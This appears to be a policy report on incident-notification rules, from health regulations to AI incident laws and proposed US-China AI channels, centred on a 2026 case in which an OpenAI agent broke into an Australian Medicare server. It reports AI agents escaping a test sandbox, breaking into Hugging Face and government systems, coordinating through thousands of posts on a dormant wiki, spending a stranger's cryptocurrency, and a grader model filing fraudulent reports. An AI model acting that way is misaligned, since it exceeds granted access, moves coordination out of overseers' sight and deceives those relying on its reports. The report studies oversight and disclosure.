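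Edelstein and colleagues also checked how well each question predicted what later happened. The investigator's answers matched the experts' verdict in 96 percent of cases for travel and trade restrictions, 81 percent for international spread, 58 percent for unusualness, and 50 percent for seriousness. Many incident rules, including those for AI, depend on the word "serious", which was the least reliable of the four criteria. The score for restrictions may be high largely because restrictions are rare, so "no" is usually the right answer. Officials in the earlier survey also found the question about spread one of the hardest to agree on, so a criterion that works well for one careful reader may still get different answers from 142 offices.

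In practice, reporting problems seem to start after officials have recognised an event. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Since officials did well at spotting notifiable events in the survey, they suspect barriers inside countries, such as poor surveillance, slow information flow, or political and economic worries. They also warn that the survey measures what officials think they should report rather than what their governments would send.

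### Whether the 2005 rules made reporting faster

In *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010) used WHO's public outbreak notices from 1996 to 2009 to estimate when each outbreak began, when it was discovered and when it was first mentioned publicly. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) extended the series by five years, to 347 outbreaks, in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*.

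A yearly gain of 7.3 percent in the table means that, on any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was 7.3 percent more likely to be found than a similar one a year earlier.

| Measure | Discovery | First public report |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay after the outbreak began, 1996–2014 | 20 days | 32 days |
| Yearly gain, 1996–2009 (Chan and colleagues) | 7.3% | 6.2% |
| Yearly gain, 1996–2014 (Kluberg and colleagues) | 5.5% | 2.5% |
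| Gain after June 2007 compared with before | 84% | 18%, not statistically significant |

Discovery became much faster after the new Regulations took effect. But a duty to notify is meant to make governments pass on what they already know, so its effect should appear mainly in the other column, where the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Even the gain in discovery is hard to attribute to the Regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues moved the dividing line from June 2007 to the same date in other years, the biggest improvement came in 2005, two years before the rules applied. Governments adopted the Regulations in 2005 and may have begun preparing straight away, which would explain the timing. But the SARS epidemic had also frightened health ministries into spending on surveillance, with or without new rules.

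Better detection technology makes the comparison harder to interpret. Over the same years, networks such as ProMED, HealthMap and Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network were collecting news of outbreaks from around the world, so outsiders learned of many outbreaks sooner, whatever governments did. A ministry that expects news of an outbreak to appear online soon has good reason to announce it first, and the data would look the same as if it had obeyed the rule. Researchers also used these three networks to date the first public report. As the networks covered more sources in more languages, the recorded dates could move earlier even if no government changed its behaviour. McAlarnen and colleagues found that a freer press and wider internet use are associated with shorter reporting delays.

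The data also don't separately measure how long a government takes to send its notice, which matters most for a disclosure rule. Kluberg and colleagues count a notification to WHO as one of several possible signs that somebody had discovered an outbreak, but not as a public report. If a government notified WHO in confidence on the second day and newspapers reported the outbreak three weeks later, the first public report would be dated to the newspaper stories. Outbreaks that a government hid successfully never appeared in WHO's notices, so they are missing from both periods.

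A fairer test would compare the listed diseases with the others, whose reporting depends on judgment. If the fixed list works, reports of polio and new influenza strains should have sped up after 2007 by more than reports of, say, cholera, which also benefited from the internet. Polio and H5 influenza account for 63 of the 347 outbreaks. Kluberg and colleagues say there were too few outbreaks each year to divide by type of disease, so this comparison has not been made.

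### The fear of closed borders

Under the fourth question in Annex 2, a risk of travel or trade restrictions counts in favour of sending a notice. A state is therefore more likely to owe a notice when sending it may be most expensive, which gives the state an incentive to withhold it.

The fear is realistic. In November 2021 South Africa promptly announced the COVID-19 variant later named Omicron, and within days many governments stopped flights from southern Africa. Haustein and colleagues, citing Baker and Fidler's *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006), note that political and economic concerns were already recognised as important obstacles to reporting under the older Regulations.

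In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5 percent of officials said they had ever decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency. Most of the reasons were practical, such as that the outbreak was local or that the infected people had already gone home, but one reply was "maybe fear of its impact". The true share is probably higher, because officials may be reluctant to admit to such a decision and may never hear about an outbreak that somebody more senior has decided to suppress.

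The delay figures are also weak evidence that governments with less to fear from journalists withhold bad news for longer, though Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend by type of government. They sorted outbreaks into four groups by how democratic the country was at the time. In the most democratic group, the median outbreak took 17 days to discover and 23 to reach the public. In the least democratic group, it took 10 days to discover and about 32 to reach the public. From the most to the least democratic group, the gaps between the two medians were 6, 8.5, 12 and 22.5 days. Subtracting medians is crude, however, and the groups are small.

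Whether fear of losing trade leads a government to hide an outbreak depends partly on how likely WHO's other sources are to reveal it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government expects to lose 10 in trade if it reports an outbreak. If it hides the outbreak and the news gets out, it loses 15, because other states trust it less and keep their borders closed for longer. Hiding is then the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above two thirds. If reporting also brings medical help worth 4, reporting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 40 percent.

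Outbreak reporting therefore involves two incentives that the grid case lacks. A state with an epidemic often needs foreign help, and it often can't keep the epidemic secret for long. State A, whose laboratory has lost an agent, may want nothing from B except that it stay calm.

### What the 2024 amendments left alone

After COVID-19, several governments tried to close the gap in the deadline. In WHO's compilation of proposals (2023), India, the United States and New Zealand asked for a 48-hour limit on the assessment itself, counted from when the focal point receives the relevant information. Russia and Malaysia suggested nearly the same rule.

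In the amended text, which the Council of the EU has published, the 24 hours still run from the assessment, with no limit on how long the assessment takes. Governments were more willing to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a mechanism to coordinate the funding of national health capacities. The German Federal Ministry of Health describes both in *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*. In countries where the main obstacle to reporting is a lack of laboratories, the money may help more than a tighter deadline would, but it doesn't address the problem of governments that know about an outbreak and prefer not to report it.

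The World Health Assembly adopted the amendments in June 2024, WHO (2024) formally notified governments that September, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for every state that had not objected in time. *Update from the World Health Organization*, a 2026 WHO presentation, reports that they bind 184 of 197 states. The other 13 were Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the Philippines, Slovakia and the United States. States can withdraw an objection later, so the list may shrink, and some of the 13 may only have needed more time. Germany, for instance, had to pass a law before it could accept the changes.

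The United States objected deliberately. HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) announced the decision on 18 July 2025 in the names of the health secretary and the secretary of state. Only a few years earlier, the United States had been asking for a stricter reporting deadline. The 13 states still have to report because they remain under the earlier version of the Regulations, but the episode shows that one government may draft a disclosure rule that a later government has to follow.

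### An automatic trigger that acted late

After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when money reached West Africa too slowly, the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to help the poorest countries. Part of the facility was insurance meant to replace judgment with conditions fixed in advance. Investors bought bonds, and if an outbreak met the conditions, they would lose some of their money to the affected countries.

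The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. There had to be at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the developing countries that the Bank serves. At least two countries had to have 20 or more deaths each. Confirmed cases had to exceed 20 percent of the total, at least 12 weeks had to have passed since the outbreak began, and the number of cases in those developing countries had to be growing exponentially. An outside company, AIR Worldwide, did the calculation from WHO's figures, so no minister or bank official could speed up or delay the result.

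The 12-week condition alone ruled out any payment before 24 March 2020, counting from 31 December 2019, when news of the outbreak in China emerged. The growth condition was met last, on 31 March. AIR needed another week of data to confirm this and announced it on 17 April. Ten days later the facility allocated $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, and all the money had arrived by 30 September.

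WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January through a process that relies on expert judgment. The automatic trigger for the same pandemic activated two months later.

Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds* describes a four-month wait to find out whether the World Bank's pandemic bonds would pay at all. The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020) reports that disaster-aid specialists harshly criticized the delay. When the Bank confirmed the payout, Strohecker (2020) noted in *Coronavirus spread triggers World Bank pandemic bond payout* that it was still unclear when the countries would receive the money. The Bank did not renew the insurance after it expired in July 2020.

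The Bank argues in its defence that it was still early for the poorest countries, which accounted for only 0.62 percent of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met. That figure is weak evidence, because a country with few tests reports few cases. For the same reason, a trigger based on confirmed cases and deaths will tend to be slowest where surveillance is worst.

The facility also had a cash fund, and a committee had to approve each use of it. The fund paid out $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, transferring the money within days of each approval. The insurance paid nothing for either outbreak.

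The trigger was late because its designers, working from records of past epidemics, chose conditions that could be met only after many people had died in several countries. An equivalent AI rule would require A to notify B only after two power grids had failed, the failures were spreading, and three months had passed. Investors who could lose $130 million understandably want that kind of certainty. A mistaken notice loses far less money, so a warning rule can use an earlier sign, such as an AI system being outside its developer's control for an hour, if B can tolerate the false alarms.

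## AI incident reporting laws and what happened in 2026

Most government reporting rules for AI also apply only after somebody has suffered harm, and none of the main ones requires notice to a foreign government. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI got into an Australian government server, and OpenAI told Australia in September.

### Five sets of reporting rules

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the most capable general models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that train such models. China's nearest equivalent is its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which apply to anyone who operates a network there.

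| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Regulator in the EU country where it happened | August 2026 in the original timetable |
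| EU code of practice | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a breach | EU AI Office and national authorities | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
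| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator | January 2027 |
| China's incident measures | A network incident above a set size, such as a leak of a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial internet regulator | November 2025 |

Article 73's start date depends on when the Act's high-risk rules take effect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

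Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, to California only if someone dies or is injured. The law defines catastrophic harm as, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU code, uses nearly the same figures.

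A developer must report an incident that harmed no one only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. In the grid case, an agent that had escaped but not yet done any damage would probably not have to be reported unless it had also deceived the laboratory in this way.

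The EU code requires reporting earlier, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers that signed the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Someone must still decide whether a breach is serious.

China's measures leave the least to judgment because they set numerical thresholds for reporting. For example, a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to require a report. But the operator of the damaged network is the one that reports, and it reports to its own authorities. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into a foreign power company without harming any network in China, the laboratory might have nothing to report.

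The effect of a deadline also depends on when it starts to run. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer can delay the deadline by continuing to investigate. The International Health Regulations have the same gap. Article 73 handles this better because its outer limit runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the company may send an incomplete report first.

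The company first decides whether an incident must be reported. Under OpenAI's framework, staff investigate the incident, analyse whether any law requires a report, and then collect information for the authorities "if an incident is determined to be reportable". A regulator may later disagree with a decision not to report, but only if it learns of the incident some other way.

### No duty to tell another country

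The recipients in the table are all domestic or, for the EU, in Brussels and the member states. SB 53 allows California to pass reports on to its legislature, governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments.

An American company that sells in the EU has to follow EU law, which can require it to report incidents to the EU. These reports are useful to Europeans, but the requirement depends on the EU's power over its own market. Australia had no such law in June 2026, and a rival state that bans American models would have no American sellers to regulate.

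A government can tell a rival only what it knows, so these laws also limit what it could disclose. The hypothetical treaty at the start of this report gave state A two hours to notify state B. Under SB 53, a laboratory can take 15 days to report most incidents to an emergency office in California, which may forward the report to Washington but doesn't have to. To meet a two-hour deadline between states, domestic law would have to require much faster reporting.

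### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and publishes its statistics through an online portal. In June, OpenAI was testing an experimental internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. Someone had asked the model to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in parts of Victoria. It couldn't find the figures, so it got into the portal's server.

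Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 23 November his government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) collects other dates from press reports and OpenAI's own account.

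| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have now heard |
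| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

(Albanese dates the breach to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.)

Australia learned of the break-in by email 83 days after it happened. For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out only because the Hugging Face break-in in July had led it to review old test and training runs, of which there were billions. OpenAI had known for 29 days by the time the email arrived.

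OpenAI said it took 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded the point again before Australian lawmakers on 6 October.

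The delayed notice still contained an error. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of September OpenAI was saying the model had retrieved some. An early notice marked "preliminary" would have had the same error, but it would have let Services Australia start changing its passwords in August.

OpenAI also emailed the notice to an inbox unsuited to emergencies, which the agency checked once a day and where members of the public report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability". This is how a security researcher would report a bug in somebody else's website. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, written for that kind of report, says the company "may" share information with government cyber agencies in certain circumstances. A reader of the email could easily have thought the main news was the flaw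 in the server, rather than an AI agent's use of it.

OpenAI's agents had reached three other Australian bodies in June. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia. It told the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day the story broke.

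The last of these shows how a company can use its discretion. OpenAI said the incident at the institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because the agents seemed to have retrieved only public statistics. But the agents had also tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. Under a rule that counts only successful break-ins, the receiver would not learn from failed attempts that an agent is looking for a way in. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had applied them correctly.

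It is also uncertain how serious the Medicare break-in was. Bot Mutiny describes an analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which found that the portal had allowed guests to query it since March 2025. The agent may have done partly what guests were permitted to do. That analysis came out before OpenAI said that the model had also run commands and retrieved credentials. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the logs that could resolve the question.

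### Would any of the laws have required a notice?

None of the five sets of rules clearly covered the Medicare incident, even leaving aside where it happened.

Article 73 applies only to incidents that involve a high-risk system and one of the listed harms. OpenAI's model was an internal experiment, and nobody was hurt. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). SB 53 covered OpenAI but not this incident, because there was no injury or catastrophe and the model got around a website's controls rather than deceiving its developer. The RAISE Act had not taken effect, and its triggers are similar, so it probably would not have covered the incident either.

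The EU code comes closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed it in full, and an agent that runs commands on a government server might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. But OpenAI's framework covers purely internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when the models get around oversight. If the incident did count, the report was due by 17 August, 24 days before the email. It would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which had no duty to notify the Australian government.

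China's measures would have put the duty to report on the victim. An Australian version would have required Services Australia to report within hours of learning of a large enough incident. But Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI's email, so the rule would not have affected the 83 days. It might have shortened the four days the agency then took to tell the Signals Directorate.

Tighter deadlines would have helped only partly. If New York's 72-hour deadline had been in force, covered the incident, required notice to Australia and started running on 12 August, OpenAI's notice would have been due by 15 August, 57 days after the break-in. The remaining delay came from a failure to detect the break-in sooner, and reporting deadlines apply only after someone has noticed an incident.

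According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations on 10 November, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover cyber incidents involving agents and misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system does something its developer did not want. A law written that way could require a company to report an incident before anyone has been harmed. It would cover the Medicare break-in and perhaps the failed attempts at the health institute.

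The government has so far committed to less than that. "Consider" does not commit it to act, and new laws will not start before 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). Ministers have promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) describes the regulator as still a plan. "Rapidly" sets no deadline, so a company could argue that it was still investigating, as OpenAI was for 29 days.

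The same package could also discourage reporting. One of its suggestions is to make it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. A company that promptly reported an incident might then be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, so the law would need some protection for those who report.

### Incidents that OpenAI chose to publish

On 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia, OpenAI described six cases of misaligned behaviour and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company tracks, investigates and reports such behaviour. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

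These triggers suit early warning better than those in the laws because they depend on what the system did rather than on the damage. But the framework is voluntary, and as Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, OpenAI can keep cases to itself. The first six cases did not include the Medicare break-in, though Services Australia had only just confirmed the flaw, so OpenAI may have had good reason not to publicise it yet.

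By mid-October the list had grown to 19. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI disclosed four of them that week. In one, which OpenAI rated "critical", a model bypassed the controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI did not name the government. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

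All four had happened in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In July, even an honest OpenAI could have reported at most one. In the concealment example, silence reassures B only if A reports at least 42 percent of dangers, so even an honest sender that finds only a quarter of them can't reassure B by staying silent. Four incidents that the company chose to publish are a poor basis for estimating a detection rate, but they suggest that B should ask how much of a laboratory's activity anyone monitors.

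Detection may have improved since. OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluation runs and all its reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training). The latest of the 19 incidents happened on 6 October and was public by 16 October. In that incident, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Graders are one way a developer might learn that an agent has misbehaved, but in the hospital case the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour.

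Readers cannot tell from the list how many incidents OpenAI left out. A reader who sees 19 reports from one company and none from another might conclude that the second company's agents behave better, when that company may just publish less. A government that judged companies by the number of incidents they published would give them a reason to publish none.

### Hugging Face and the German wiki

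The break-in that set off OpenAI's review became public much faster. In July, agents escaped their sandbox during an OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 July, Fortune had reported OpenAI's admission that its models had done it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August.

However, researchers and journalists reported a related incident in early September before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, which they used as a message board. Agents had communicated in the same way during the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the break-in. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had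 discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security incident, which companies have an established routine for handling, and the wiki as an example of misalignment, like others it had shared as research. The Next Web considers the distinction real, and notes that an abandoned wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit the EU code's categories either. But the distinction also determined how quickly the public learned that agents had coordinated without permission. A rival government might find that coordination more alarming than the security incident.

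The Medicare incident had a victim and a security flaw, and the notice was still slow, so the label can't be the whole explanation. The speed of notice may also have depended on what outsiders could see. Hugging Face is a technology company and had strong reason to investigate an attack on its own systems, whereas Services Australia had not noticed the agent and nobody was reading the wiki. Three incidents at one company are too few to separate these influences from others, such as how serious each incident looked at the time.

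Legal pressure also came fastest where the facts were public. Fifteen American states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about Hugging Face, according to The Next Web. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. As of 24 September, OpenAI had faced no sanction over Medicare.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

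Leading AI developers publish safety policies in which they state what they will do if their models become dangerous enough. These policies are precommitted rules in a sense, but a developer can rewrite its own.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's later document for regulators uses the much lower legal thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI explains that the two documents serve different purposes, but the damage threshold it chose for itself was at least a hundred times higher than the one California later wrote into law. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

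Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise to hold back training if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. The new version relies more on published plans and regular risk reports. The change resembles the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott described, since the promise made sense when no competitor was close but later became hard to keep.

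SB 53 partly addresses this. A large developer must publish its safety framework, and California can fine the developer up to $1 million for not following it. If the developer substantially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see that a developer has weakened its framework, but only afterwards, and the law doesn't require the delay before changes take effect that Kydland and Prescott recommended. The fine is also small for a company like OpenAI, which is giving Australian organisations credits from a $1 billion cybersecurity fund.

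In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed the threshold in its policy for AI greatly speeding up AI research. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that it understated the acceleration. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

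Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

One can read this as a self-set threshold working, because Anthropic announced something unwelcome about itself based on a forecast when it could have waited for firmer evidence. But an outside evaluator had just published a similar conclusion, so the announcement is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if nobody had been checking. Anthropic also made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Investors can sue over misleading statements in an S-1, which gives a company the kind of liability that Schelling thought made promises believable.

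Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. B would be in the same position if an inspector were allowed into A's laboratory but not allowed to describe it.

### What carries over from companies to governments

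Almost all of this evidence concerns companies, and a company that reports late can lose customers, be sued or come under a new regulator. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to answer questions from an Australian parliamentary committee. No committee in Canberra or Beijing could have summoned the American president. The pressure that led OpenAI to apologize would therefore be largely missing between rival states.

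A state might also have stronger reasons than OpenAI to disclose an incident, since a rival could mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. India faced that risk when its missile landed in Pakistan, but still took 48 hours to acknowledge it.

The detection problem applies fully to disclosure rules between states. A government depends on its laboratories to discover what their agents have done, and OpenAI, one of the world's best-funded laboratories, took 54 days to find out about the Medicare portal incident. If OpenAI had been under a treaty duty to disclose in July, its silence would have been honest but would have wrongly implied that nothing had happened. A rule between states needs some standard for monitoring so that the receiving state can judge how reliably silence indicates that no incident occurred.

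The Medicare documents contain some evidence about a government, but only as the recipient of a warning. Australia was a friendly country, the company was offering to help, and nobody had to wonder whether the warning was a trick. The news still took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office and the officials in charge of national cybersecurity. Those nine days included a weekend and some time sensibly spent confirming that the flaw was real.

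Australian officials also wanted to control the announcement, and government staff worried that OpenAI would publish before ministers were ready. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. A government this careful about an incident in which it was the victim would presumably be at least as careful about one that began in its own country's laboratories.

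*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) records Albanese's complaint about the company's delay, which was much longer than his own government's. Even the government's delay would be too long for a power grid. In the opening example, B needs to decide the same night whether to isolate its network. If A's notice had gone to an inbox that somebody checks once a day, B might have read it too late to act, even if it arrived on time.

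## Proposals for AI notification between states and the means of making them binding

In September, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI incident channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November, the AI channel still had no published trigger for alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

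The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, while Beijing promised one for "AI incidents". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". Under the American wording, an official who wanted to avoid disclosing an AI agent's escape could argue that the channel didn't cover it because the agent was far from superintelligent.

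US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would also share testing methods. Each government would decide whether its own incident was "serious" enough to report. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. She suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other.

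Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

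### Channels without triggers

International organisations mostly collect and discuss incidents after the fact. The OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, runs a monitor that classifies news stories about AI as incidents or hazards. One entry, *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026), covers Bessent's talks with China and includes a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The OECD has also drafted a common reporting framework, which a treaty could use as the basis for its reporting forms. The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue in 2025, but neither includes a duty to report incidents.

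Since November 2024, national AI institutes have shared research and testing methods through an international network that excludes China. China has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as pivotal for the country's governance of advanced AI. The association's engineers could be a useful contact point. But the network was built for continuing exchanges of safety knowledge, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes from formal notices to a designated authority.

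Most published proposals are also for channels. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh point out that a call on the existing defence line between Washington and Beijing requires 48 hours' notice. They propose a civilian line, perhaps run by the State Department and China's foreign ministry with support from technical agencies. They define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Use of the line would be voluntary, even for incidents that meet this definition.

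In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that officials meet regularly, as the two countries' militaries do to discuss safety at sea. The officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards, so they would negotiate what triggers a notification. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a plan by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline, which a government could use to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Jiang also proposes red lines, such as a ban on AI systems attacking nuclear command networks on their own, but these restrict what states do without requiring them to report anything.

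*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short, unsigned brief, does set numerical thresholds. Governments would report when an AI system kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses above $200,000 or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour. The report would be due within 48 hours of the incident and must cover the type of failure, its impact and whether it has been contained. Reporting would still be voluntary and would begin only after harm had occurred. The deadline would also have passed long before OpenAI knew what its agent had done in Australia.

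### A specimen rule

None of these proposals combines an enforceable duty to notify with a trigger that applies before anyone gets hurt. The table sets out an invented rule between A and B that has both. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Element | Specimen rule |
|---|---|
| Event | An outsider obtains a copy of a covered model's weights; or a covered agent runs for an hour on machines that its developer does not control; or a covered agent gains access that nobody granted it to a computer in the other state |
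| Evidence | Records that fit one of these events, unless the developer can show before the deadline that they are mistaken |
| Deadline | Two hours after the laboratory's systems first record the event; a late notice must give the dates of both the record and its discovery |
| Minimum content | The type of event, when it began, which of the receiver's networks the agent reached, whether it is still running, and the telephone number of an engineer |
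| Recipient | A center in the other state with staff on duty day and night, who must acknowledge the notice within 15 minutes and pass it to their cyber agency |
| Near misses | A quarterly count of agents that got past a containment barrier |

A's lawyers might prefer to wait until an event is more likely than not, but B would want to act sooner. In the grid case, B isolates its network once the probability of danger passes 20 percent. If A's engineers had to be more than 50 percent sure, B would hear nothing about intrusions they considered 30 or 40 percent likely. The specimen rule therefore requires only that the records be consistent with an intrusion, which gives B more false alarms.

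Suppose that at midnight 900 gigabytes leave a server that holds the weights of a covered model. A thief may have taken the data, or an engineer may have started an unregistered backup. The notice is due at 2 a.m. unless the developer can show that the transfer was harmless. Somebody has to decide how much proof is enough, whether a contractor is an outsider, and whether two thirds of an encrypted file is a copy.

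The thief might also be one of B's agents. Karson and Koh would exclude clearly hostile acts by either state from their channel, and it is hard to imagine A's security service agreeing to tell B that it had noticed B's theft. But if the rule made such an exception, A's officials could avoid giving notice of any theft by saying they suspected B.

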